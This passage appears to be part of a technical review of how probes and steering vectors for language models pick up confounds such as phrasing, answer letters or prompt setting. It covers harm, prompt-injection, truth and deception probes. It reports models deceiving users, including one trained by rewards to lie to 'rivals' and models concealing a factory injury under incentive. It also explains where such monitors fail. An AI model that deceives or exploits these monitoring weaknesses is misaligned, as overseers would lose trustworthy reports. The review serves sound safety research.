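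XSTest contains the kind of example that Wang and colleagues' training data lacked. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts that reuse their alarming words. For example, the question about the Python process is paired with one about how to kill a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest in four base models and always tested them on prompt types absent from training.

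Tsatsos measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. With alarming words in both classes, the probes captured information that simple text features miss. The text classifier still did better than chance, so even XSTest's wording partly predicts whether a prompt is safe.

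On OR-Bench, a set of prompts compiled by other researchers, the same probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and almost no ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. The benign labels come from OR-Bench's moderation process, so some of these false alarms may be labelling errors. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

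Thresholds also transferred poorly. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because the toxic prompts scored lower overall. Something similar may have happened in Wang and colleagues' tests. If every score drops on a new collection, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful requests and still rank them above harmless ones.

David and Fomin (2026) measured ranking directly in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They trained probes on a mixture of safety benchmarks and tested them on a held-out benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on HarmBench was 0.81. This is much better than Wang and colleagues' accuracies would suggest, though the broader training mixture probably helped as well.

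David and Fomin then added a short instruction after each request, asking the model to classify it, and took the representation at the end of the instruction. This raised the HarmBench figure to 0.91, and the average over benchmarks by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the researchers don't claim that the probe detects harm itself. The instruction makes the classes easier to separate on new data, but the results don't show which variable separates them.

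### Which additions remove which shortcut

The most informative test of a repair concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Kale and Vishwanath studied probes that should fire when an agent has just read such instructions. These probes target injection rather than harm, but the data had the same defect.

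The standard training data consist of moments just after an injection and, for contrast, other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two groups also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier using only seven features of this sort, such as the number of messages so far, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model.

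Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has a harmless notice inside the injection's formatting. They trained the same type of classifier with each addition separately and measured how often it raised false alarms. These are the medians for six models, on applications that the probes had seen in training:

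| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard and both | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mostly removed the reliance on position but did little about formatting. Look-alikes mostly removed the reliance on formatting and also helped with position. An equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than the twins, so the twins' benefit came mainly from the matching, not from having more harmless data.

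The added look-alikes all used one attack format, and the improvement carried over only partly to others. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other formats, the probe trained with the full set of additions flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. In applications absent from training, its false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probe caught 95%. Fewer false alarms alone therefore don't show that a probe has found the right variable, since it may also have become less sensitive to real attacks.

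Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, applied matching from the start and on a much larger scale. They found that one can predict the labels in many public safety datasets from simple word counts, and that probes on some of these datasets are nearly perfect after only 32 examples. They built six datasets of matched pairs, each with up to a million examples. For the general harm dataset, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources and gave each a harmless counterpart. For example, a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home became one about printing "stage money" notes.

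Matching wording within each pair doesn't stop a word from appearing more often on one side of the pairs across the whole dataset. Wu and Wei therefore tracked such words while generating the pairs and had later pairs use them on the other side. Across 20 base models, probe error fell with model size on all six tasks. This is consistent with the probe using the model's understanding of a request, but larger models may also represent wording in more detail.

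Some confounding could remain even here, because the words that distinguish the twins can differ in more than harm. "Stage money" signals a legitimate purpose, as does "five bags of your own" in the harmless twin of a request about shoplifting. If many harmless twins contain such a signal, a probe could learn to detect reassurance, even if individual words are balanced. Harmful requests that include a false reassurance would test for this.

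### Instructions and statements

Wording also includes grammar. In a study posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher argued that the refusal direction mostly tracks grammatical register, meaning whether a sentence gives an instruction or states a fact. The researcher wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful instruction, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", a harmless version with "candle" in place of "bomb", and a matching statement about each item.

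The researcher projected all 80 sentences onto a refusal direction in nine models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The researcher measured each factor's effect using partial eta squared, which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It averaged 0.638 for register and 0.083 for harmful content. In 77% of comparisons, the harmless sentence scored higher than the harmful one. The researcher concluded that the direction is about grammar and suggested that models may not represent harm linearly at all.

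The experiment shows that register has a large effect on these representations. But the direction it used was not the usual mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, and each choice made in constructing that direction made it less likely to capture harm.

The direction came from 15 pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The phrases in each pair differ in how an assistant talks, so there is little reason to expect the direction to measure the harm in a user's request.

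The representations were also averages over all the tokens in a sentence. These models process text from left to right, so the representations of tokens before "bomb" cannot reflect it. If each word is one token, the first eight representations in "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" are identical to those in the candle version. Averaging over nine tokens shrinks the difference at the last token to a ninth of its size. Turning the instruction into a statement changes nearly every token, so its effect survives the averaging. Zhao and colleagues had found the clearest signal of harm at the last token of the instruction, where averaging does not dilute it.

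Finally, the researcher took the first principal component of the differences between paired phrases. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean before finding the axis of greatest variation. Here the mean is the average difference between paired phrases, so the standard procedure would discard what the pairs have in common and keep whatever varies most between them.

To address the objection that a better direction might exist, the researcher built a second one from 20 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Both members of each pair were instructions, so differences in register should have cancelled out. But partial eta squared was 0.613 for register and only 0.006 for content.

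This result is weaker evidence against linear harm directions than it looks. Using a principal component is again a problem, since the pairs ranged from explosives to ransomware and the main variation between them could easily be topic. But even a perfect steering direction for harm could give a similar result, because reading with a steering direction can mix in other variables, as refusal did in the first linear example. If the register vector has a large component along the harm vector, register will dominate the scores. Matched pairs remove register from the estimate of the steering direction, but register can still affect the projection of other sentences.

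So the study gives researchers a good reason to keep register the same in safe and unsafe examples, but it is not good evidence that harm lacks a direction. Register in this broad sense probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results, because Alpaca also consists largely of instructions ("Give three tips for staying healthy"). Their probes must have used narrower differences in phrasing.

### Detecting a concept without examples of it

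Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be if it is never exposed to the concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as horse, car and building.

For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then collected images without the concept that this probe had flagged by mistake. For horses, these might be pictures of empty pastures. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept. Although the second probe had never been trained on images of horses, they could test it as a horse detector.

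These second probes were 74% accurate on average, and the ordinary ones were 81% accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Some of that similarity comes from the design, since the second probe was trained on the first probe's mistakes. The accuracy is more informative because it shows that features that occur without the concept were enough to reproduce most of the ordinary probe's performance. An accuracy of 81% is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the concept.

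Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of mean-difference vectors from 80% to 54%. Much of this loss probably came from reliance on the background. Pasting objects onto random backgrounds makes odd images, which could lower any probe's accuracy, but the accuracy of probes trained to locate the object within the image fell only from 63% to 59%.

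More training data helped the ordinary probes but not the mean-difference vectors. The researchers attribute this to averaging. If a nuisance feature is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the mean, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it.

The phrasing example shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a fraction f of the benign requests use the malicious set's phrasing. The mean difference is then

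d = (2, 4 − 4f).

With no benign requests in the harmful requests' phrasing, the mean difference d is (2, 4). If such requests make up 1% of the benign examples, d is (2, 3.96), and at 50% it is (2, 2), with equal components for phrasing and harm. It reaches the harm direction, (2, 0), only when all the benign requests use that phrasing. The support vector machine in the same example switches to the harm direction after a single matched request. Real data are noisier, so a classifier would need more than one, but a few can be enough to correct it. The mean difference stays confounded until the phrasing is equally common in both classes, either in the data itself or after researchers weight the examples.

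## Multiple-choice answers and the letters that mark them

Using the same text in both classes is one way to keep their wording from differing. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) does this with multiple-choice questions. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* to steer chat models toward or away from behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy (putting agreement with the user before the truth) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change).

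In one of the researchers' corrigibility questions, the user proposes to replace the model's core goal. Option A accepts the new goal and option B objects. The researchers make two copies of the question, add "(A)" to one and "(B)" to the other, and subtract the representation at the letter B from the representation at the letter A. They average these differences over 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour. To steer the model, they add a multiple of this mean-difference direction at every token after the user's prompt.

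Rimsky and colleagues argue that keeping the rest of the prompt constant cancels out confounding variables. This is right for everything before the answer, including topic and phrasing, but not for the answer letter, which is the only difference between the two copies.

### Balancing the letters

Let b be 1 for the answer that shows the behaviour and −1 for the other, and let l be 1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose a representation is b·a_b + l·a_l, plus a part that belongs to the question and cancels. If A shows the behaviour in a fraction q of the questions, the mean difference is

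d = 2a_b + 2(2q − 1)a_l.

The letter vector cancels only when q = ½. Tossing a coin for each question brings q close to ½. With 290 questions, the typical size of 2q − 1 is about 0.06. But if the letter vector were ten times as long as the behaviour vector, the leftover letter component would still be more than half as long as the behaviour component. It's therefore safer to balance the letters exactly.

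The letter vector seems substantial. Rimsky and colleagues found that representations at the answer always cluster by letter, but cluster by behaviour only in later layers. They mention randomising the letters for two benchmark tests, but not for the questions that produced the vectors.

*Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, a 2023 forum post by the method's first author, recommends randomising which letter marks the sycophantic answer. The post also reports that adding the sycophancy vector made models more likely to choose A over B in neutral questions. An uneven split of letters between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would explain this, but other explanations are possible.

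### Letter effects that survive balancing

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters, and "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, for 40 datasets and two models. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer grew as they added more of the steering vector. In several datasets, the preference fell instead for nearly half the questions.

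Part of this variation depended on which letter marked the intended answer. One corrigibility vector worked better when it was B, while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Suppose a vector pushes the model toward the intended answer by β and toward A by δ, regardless of which answer A marks. Its effect is then β + δ when A is the intended answer and β − δ when B is. If δ is larger than β, the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer on half of a balanced set, even though its average effect, β, is positive.

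In the linear example, balancing removes a_l from the average, so any remaining δ would have to come from how later layers respond to a_b. Tan and colleagues conclude that balancing the dataset is not enough to fix the problem.

Prompt format also matters more generally. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and no type was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions.

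### Reassigning letters after extraction

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested for letter effects by freezing a direction and then changing what the letters mean. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The scenarios in each pair share a setting and behaviour, and differ only in a detail such as the person's role.

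The prompt lists A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and ends with "Answer:". Gao and colleagues take the representation at that point, whereas the original method first appends a letter. Each letter keeps the same meaning throughout extraction, so a model about to answer "expected" is also about to answer "C". Meaning and letter are therefore perfectly confounded, as harm and refusal were when r = s.

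The researchers built three directions (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the starting one, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. After a reassignment, this effect splits into a letter effect, which compares the letters that originally marked the two answers, and a meaning effect, which compares the letters that mark them now. In the table, T, N and E stand for taboo, normal and expected.

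| Meanings of A/B/C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| T/N/E (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| E/T/N | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| N/E/T | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| N/T/E | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| T/E/N | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| E/N/T | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect was larger under all five reassignments. Under E/T/N, steering still favoured the original letters by 3.00 but moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning.

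The −0.33 still suggests some push toward the intended meaning, because steering that affected only letters would have given a much lower figure. Suppose such steering raised the target's original letter by 1.5, lowered the starting answer's by 1.5 and left the third alone. The taboo-to-expected direction would then raise C and lower A. Under E/T/N, A means expected and B means taboo, so the meaning effect would be −1.5. The other two directions give the same figure.

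If the effects of letters and meaning add and the third option is always neutral, we can solve for both effects under each reassignment. The averages are about 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning, which add up to roughly the original gain of 4.63. So letters account for perhaps four-fifths of that gain, though the estimate for meaning ranges from about 0 to 2.2 across the reassignments.

### Separating letters from rows

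In these tests, A was always in the first row and C in the third, so the letter effect could have been a preference for a row. Gao and colleagues therefore independently varied the assignment of meanings (six options), the row order (six options) and the set of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3). This gives 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 conditions for each direction and test pair. A symbol's index is its place in its own set, so C, Z and 3 share an index.

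Take the taboo-to-expected direction again, and suppose the test prompt lists the options in this order:

| Row | Symbol | Index | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | 3 | normal |
| 2 | X | 1 | expected |
| 3 | Y | 2 | taboo |

If the direction acts on meaning, it should raise X relative to Y. If it acts on index, it should raise Z relative to X, because "expected" had index 3 during extraction and "taboo" had index 1. If it acts on rows, it should raise Y relative to Z.

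A preference for one index cancels out of the meaning effect when averaged over all six assignments, and the reverse is also true. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the researchers excluded cases where the unsteered model failed a check on what the symbols meant. These were the averages:

| Model | Meaning effect | Index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
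| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Index matters more than row in every model, and more than meaning in all but Qwen. On average, the index effect exceeded the meaning effect even on the pairs that a model answered correctly under all six assignments. This suggests that the result isn't simply due to the models having little grasp of the meanings, although they were only 47% to 51% accurate on this task without steering, where guessing would give 33%.

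In Gemma, this "index" effect was 3.36 with A/B/C but only 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with digits. The direction seems mostly to promote the letters used during extraction, so the name "index" makes the effect sound more abstract than it is. Gao and colleagues don't claim that the models represent an abstract index either.

### Where the letter effect comes from

The letter effect depends on the layer. Gao and colleagues built directions at four depths, scaled them to equal length and measured how they changed the probabilities of the options. Halfway through the models, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.06. Three-quarters of the way through, the depth used in the main tests, the letter effect was larger by 0.24.

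The letter effect also depends on the token position. It fell from 0.218 to 0.004 when the researchers took the representations at the end of the scenario. Those representations can't contain a choice of letter, because the lettered options come later in the prompt.

To find which part of the direction was responsible, the researchers computed the gradient of the score difference between each pair of letters. This gradient gives the change in the representation that most efficiently shifts the model from one letter to the other. They collected gradients from many prompts and found that a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of their squared length.

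The part of the steering direction inside this subspace has only 15.4% of the direction's squared norm, but adding it alone produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Adding only the remaining part, which has 84.6% of the squared norm, produced 1.0%. A high cosine similarity with a good direction would be weak evidence that a vector is free of letter effects, because a fairly small component can produce almost all of them.

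### Tasks and models that favour meaning

On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect of meaning was larger than that of the letters under all five reassignments. But the directions for this dataset came from middle layers, and meaning also had the larger effect on NormBank halfway through the models. The two tests also differed in steering strength and in how closely the researchers matched the pairs, so it isn't clear that the task itself caused the different results.

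On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average across the four models favoured letters under all five reassignments, but Qwen favoured meaning under all five. The evidence that more accurate models depend less on letters is mixed. Qwen was generally the most accurate model on MNLI, but Gemma, the second most accurate, showed the strongest letter preference of the four. Since the MNLI tests used the same layers and steering strength as the NormBank tests, Qwen's result is good evidence that letter effects depend on the model, so a researcher can't assume them from the extraction format alone.

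### Steering written answers

Gao and colleagues also tested the published hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors on open-ended questions in two Llama 2 models. Three language models scored 918 written answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. On a sample of 180 answers, these scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings. The multiple-choice figures below are changes in log-probability, so only their signs are comparable with the scores for written answers.

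| Vector | Change on multiple-choice questions | Change in written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | about +3.3 | +1.60 |
| Refusal | about +3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 |

The refusal vector made the models choose the refusing option more often but had no clear effect on what they wrote. The sycophancy vector made their written answers more sycophantic but did not make them choose the sycophantic option more often. The same pattern appears in the original paper's results for the smaller model. Adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89, while the score for written refusal stayed at 4.62. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the written score from 0.58 to 1.26.

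When the researchers swapped A and B, the multiple-choice effects of the refusal and hallucination vectors stayed within about 10% of their original size. If the vectors had only promoted the letter A, the swap would have reversed their effects on each question, so a letter preference is not a good explanation for the refusal result. A vector can promote the refusing option under either letter and still fail to make a model refuse when it writes its own answer.

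In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between multiple-choice and written answers. Where the two classes were well separated, a representation's position along the steering direction predicted whether steering would work on a given multiple-choice question. The predictions were inconsistent for written answers.

### Diagnosis without a correct direction

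Gao and colleagues' test can diagnose confounding in a finished direction, even when nobody can change the data that produced it. It only requires test prompts in which the two variables no longer change together, like the cleaned prompts that separated phrasing from harm. But it can't distinguish directions that have the same effect on every output, and finding a letter effect doesn't identify the direction that would represent the meaning.

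Removing the letter component from the direction left a remainder that had even less effect on meaning than the full direction. Extracting the direction at the end of the scenario also removed most of the letter effect without strengthening the meaning effect.

Balancing the letters in the extraction data worked better. The researchers built a direction under each of the six letter assignments and averaged the six directions. With the original direction, the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect by an average of 0.58 across the 108 conditions. With the balanced direction, the meaning effect exceeded the letter effect by 0.96, although the letter effect was still slightly larger in Mistral.

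Even the balanced direction may promote the word "expected" instead of the judgement that a behaviour is expected, because the word and the judgement occur together under all six assignments. Gao and colleagues built another direction from prompts that contained a label but no scenario. This direction raised the target label by 2.6 when the models answered in words, compared with 2.8 for the original direction and 3.9 for the balanced one. A preference for a word could therefore produce much of the gain.

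Replacing the label words with invented ones breaks that link as well. The researchers told the models that "dax" means taboo, "blicket" normal and "wug" expected. The original direction favoured the correct codeword for all three contrasts in every model. This is evidence of an effect on meaning, but the prompt defined the codewords in the same order as the original options, so order could have contributed to the result.

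## True and false statements, honest and deceptive answers

Researchers can tell from the text whether a request is harmful or which letter marks an answer, but they can't tell what a model knows this way, because it may know things they don't or share their misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

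### Contrast-consistent search

CCS turns each yes-or-no question q, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺ ending with "Yes" and x⁻ ending with "No". One of the texts is true, but the method doesn't use labels for which one. Because the texts differ in their last word as well as in truth, the researchers subtract the average representation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's representation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

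They then train a linear probe whose output p(x) lies between 0 and 1, by minimising the average over all questions of

L(q) = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The total is zero only if the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other. The probe's answer to the question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

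The CCS loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true", because exchanging the two outputs for every pair leaves it at zero. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the labels and reported the better result. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Wrongly answered examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

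### Why the loss fits any feature of the question

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth at all. Let f(q) be any feature of the question with value 0 or 1, such as whether it has an even number of words, and take the probe with

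p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q).

The first term of the loss is [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = [f − f]² = 0. The second is min{f, 1 − f}² = 0, because either f or 1 − f is 0. The probe's average is ½[f + 1 − (1 − f)] = f, so it answers "yes" exactly when the number of words is even. The proof applies to each question separately, so adding more questions doesn't rule out this probe.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that this doesn't show a linear probe can compute such a function from real representations. To see what the representation must contain, let e be 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", and let g be 1 when f is 1 and −1 when f is 0. The probe's score, before conversion to a probability, must have the same sign as the product e·g, which is positive when e and g agree and negative when they differ.

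Separate vectors for e and g aren't enough. They allow only scores of the form αe + βg + b. The scores of the two cases where e and g agree add up to 2b, which would have to be positive, while the two cases where they differ also add up to 2b, which would have to be negative. Subtracting the averages removes e anyway, which leaves a score that is the same for both texts. If both texts get the same probability, the loss is at least 0.2, which it reaches at p = 0.4. A distracting feature can therefore reach zero loss only if its product with the answer word has its own component in the representation. (Because the probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, it can only approach zero in practice.)

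Truth is a product of the same kind. If c is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", a text is true when e·c = 1. Removing every such product would therefore remove truth along with the distractions. CCS can identify truth, up to sign, only if no linear probe can read the product of the answer word and any other feature of the questions.

### Experiments with distracting features

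Farquhar and colleagues tested whether models represent such products. They used pairs in which one text calls a film review positive and the other calls it negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods CCS, principal component analysis and clustering then predicted the review's sentiment no better than chance. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly recovered the added word. CCS's results depended on its random starting weights, and many of its 50 runs predicted the word perfectly.

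A probe that detected only "Banana" would score both texts in a pair equally, and its average would always be 0.5. The successful runs must therefore have used a combination of the added word and the answer.

In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. There is an obvious reason for a model to represent the product here, since it records whether the final answer agrees with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than track Alice's opinion.

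Another prompt described an Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies but were still accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly produced the right answers.

These tests used deliberately strong distractions, and with an instruction-tuned model, the unsupervised methods picked up Alice's opinion only when it was repeated several times. But a probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was still in the representations and the unsupervised methods had selected something else.

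### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain which feature CCS selects. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B using one term of the CCS loss at a time. Average accuracy on five datasets was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the representations vary most, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS picks out whatever is most prominent.

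Schouten and Bloem argue that the scores of the two texts should cancel relative to how much the scores vary. In one version of their method, they look for the unit vector v that minimises

Var(v·x⁺ + v·x⁻) − Var(v·x⁺) − Var(v·x⁻) = 2Cov(v·x⁺, v·x⁻).

This is the direction along which the two texts most consistently take opposite values. It is an eigenvector of a matrix computed directly from the data, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. Its accuracy matched that of CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

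They also distinguish the reading direction, which separates true from false texts, from the steering direction, which translates one text of a pair into the other. Using the sums x⁺ + x⁻ for the reading direction and the differences x⁺ − x⁻ for the steering direction does not separate the two, because the differences give −2Cov where the sums give 2Cov, and so have the same eigenvectors in reverse order. The method therefore assumes that the two directions are equal.

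The linear example shows the error this assumption can cause. Let s now be truth, which is opposite in the two texts, with vector (1, 0). Let r be a property of the question, which both texts share, with vector (1, 1). The steering direction is still (1, 0) and the reading direction (1, −1). If s and r vary independently with variance 1, the eigenvector is about (1, −0.62), which is 32 degrees from the steering direction and 13 degrees from the reading direction. Schouten and Bloem's other version, which compares variances by their ratio, gives (1, −1) in this example. This is the correct reading direction, but the method returns the same vector when used to find the steering direction.

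The eigenvalues are more useful, because they indicate how many directions show this contrast. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, no method did well and two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, with "The host served dinner to his guests", it contrasted guests who went hungry with guests who were gracious. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

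This makes the problem Farquhar and colleagues raised easier to detect but doesn't answer their objection. The method returns several candidates, and Schouten and Bloem had to read examples and consult the correct answers to identify them. They consider the ability to find features other than truth partly an advantage. A single large eigenvalue wouldn't show that the method had isolated truth either, because if the right answer in COPA were always the pleasant one, the method would find one direction that combined truth and sentiment.

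The same paper contains direct evidence that models represent products of concepts. From statements about cities, with and without "not", the method recovered perpendicular directions for whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains a negation. The first is the product of the other two.

### The true answer and the expected answer

Labels rule out features that differ from truth somewhere in the training data, but not features that always agree with it. Jayabahu (2026) built a game to test this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with letters whose meanings change on every trial, which prevents the letter confounding described in the previous section.

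With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe's AUC for truth on rival trials was 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same representations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may detect a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit, but the information was still there. Someone who had named the ally-trained probe a truth probe might wrongly conclude from its low AUC that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

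Probes trained on ally trials don't always follow the expected answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a Llama model told to deceive rivals, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under the same prompt with one trained under a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

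### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training data for deception probes comes from telling a model to be honest or deceptive, which confounds deception with the instruction to deceive. A monitor also has to detect deception that nobody requested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B.

Every prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. The instructed prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate an answer, or to omit relevant information. The spontaneous prompts instead gave the model a motive to deceive. In one, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. The labels for the instructed prompts came from the instructions, while GPT-4.1 Mini judged the responses to the spontaneous prompts.

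Luikham trained probes on one set and tested them on each set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive examples, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 |
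| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.530 |

The 0.893 is Luikham's best result for transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. Transfer in this direction was much worse for probes that also had to classify the type of deception. They correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications, 39% of omissions, and almost every honest response.

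Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that noisier labels made those probes rely less on the setting. The design of the data is a simpler explanation. In the instructed set, every label can be predicted from the instruction alone. In the spontaneous set, honest and deceptive responses came from the same lists of temptations and no prompt contained an instruction, so a probe had to use something else. The score of 0.530 at the end of the prompt is consistent with this, since it means the prompt revealed little about whether the model would deceive.

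Luikham also computed mean-difference directions for both sets. Over the response tokens at layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, while random directions would give about 0.011. The cosines rose after Luikham projected out the setting direction, which separates instructed from spontaneous examples.

Projecting out a direction means subtracting each vector's component along it. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, and components a and b along the setting direction, their new cosine is

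(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose the instructed direction is (1, 1, 0) and the spontaneous one is (1, 0, 1), where the second entry is the component along the setting. Their cosine is 0.5. Removing the second entry leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1) and raises the cosine to 0.71, because only the instructed direction had a component along the setting. If the spontaneous direction had the same component, removing it from both would have lowered the cosine.

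The increase is therefore evidence that the setting accounts for part of the difference between the two directions. It doesn't show that the remaining similarity comes from deception, because projection can't remove a nuisance feature that both datasets confound with deception in the same way. In both datasets, the prompt states the truth and the deceptive responses contradict it or leave it out. The shared entry in the example could therefore represent a mismatch between response and prompt, which the projection would leave unchanged. Fiction that contradicts a fact in the prompt at the user's request would help separate this mismatch from deception, because it contains the mismatch but deceives nobody.

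Steering gives a different kind of evidence. The judge rated the steered responses for deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

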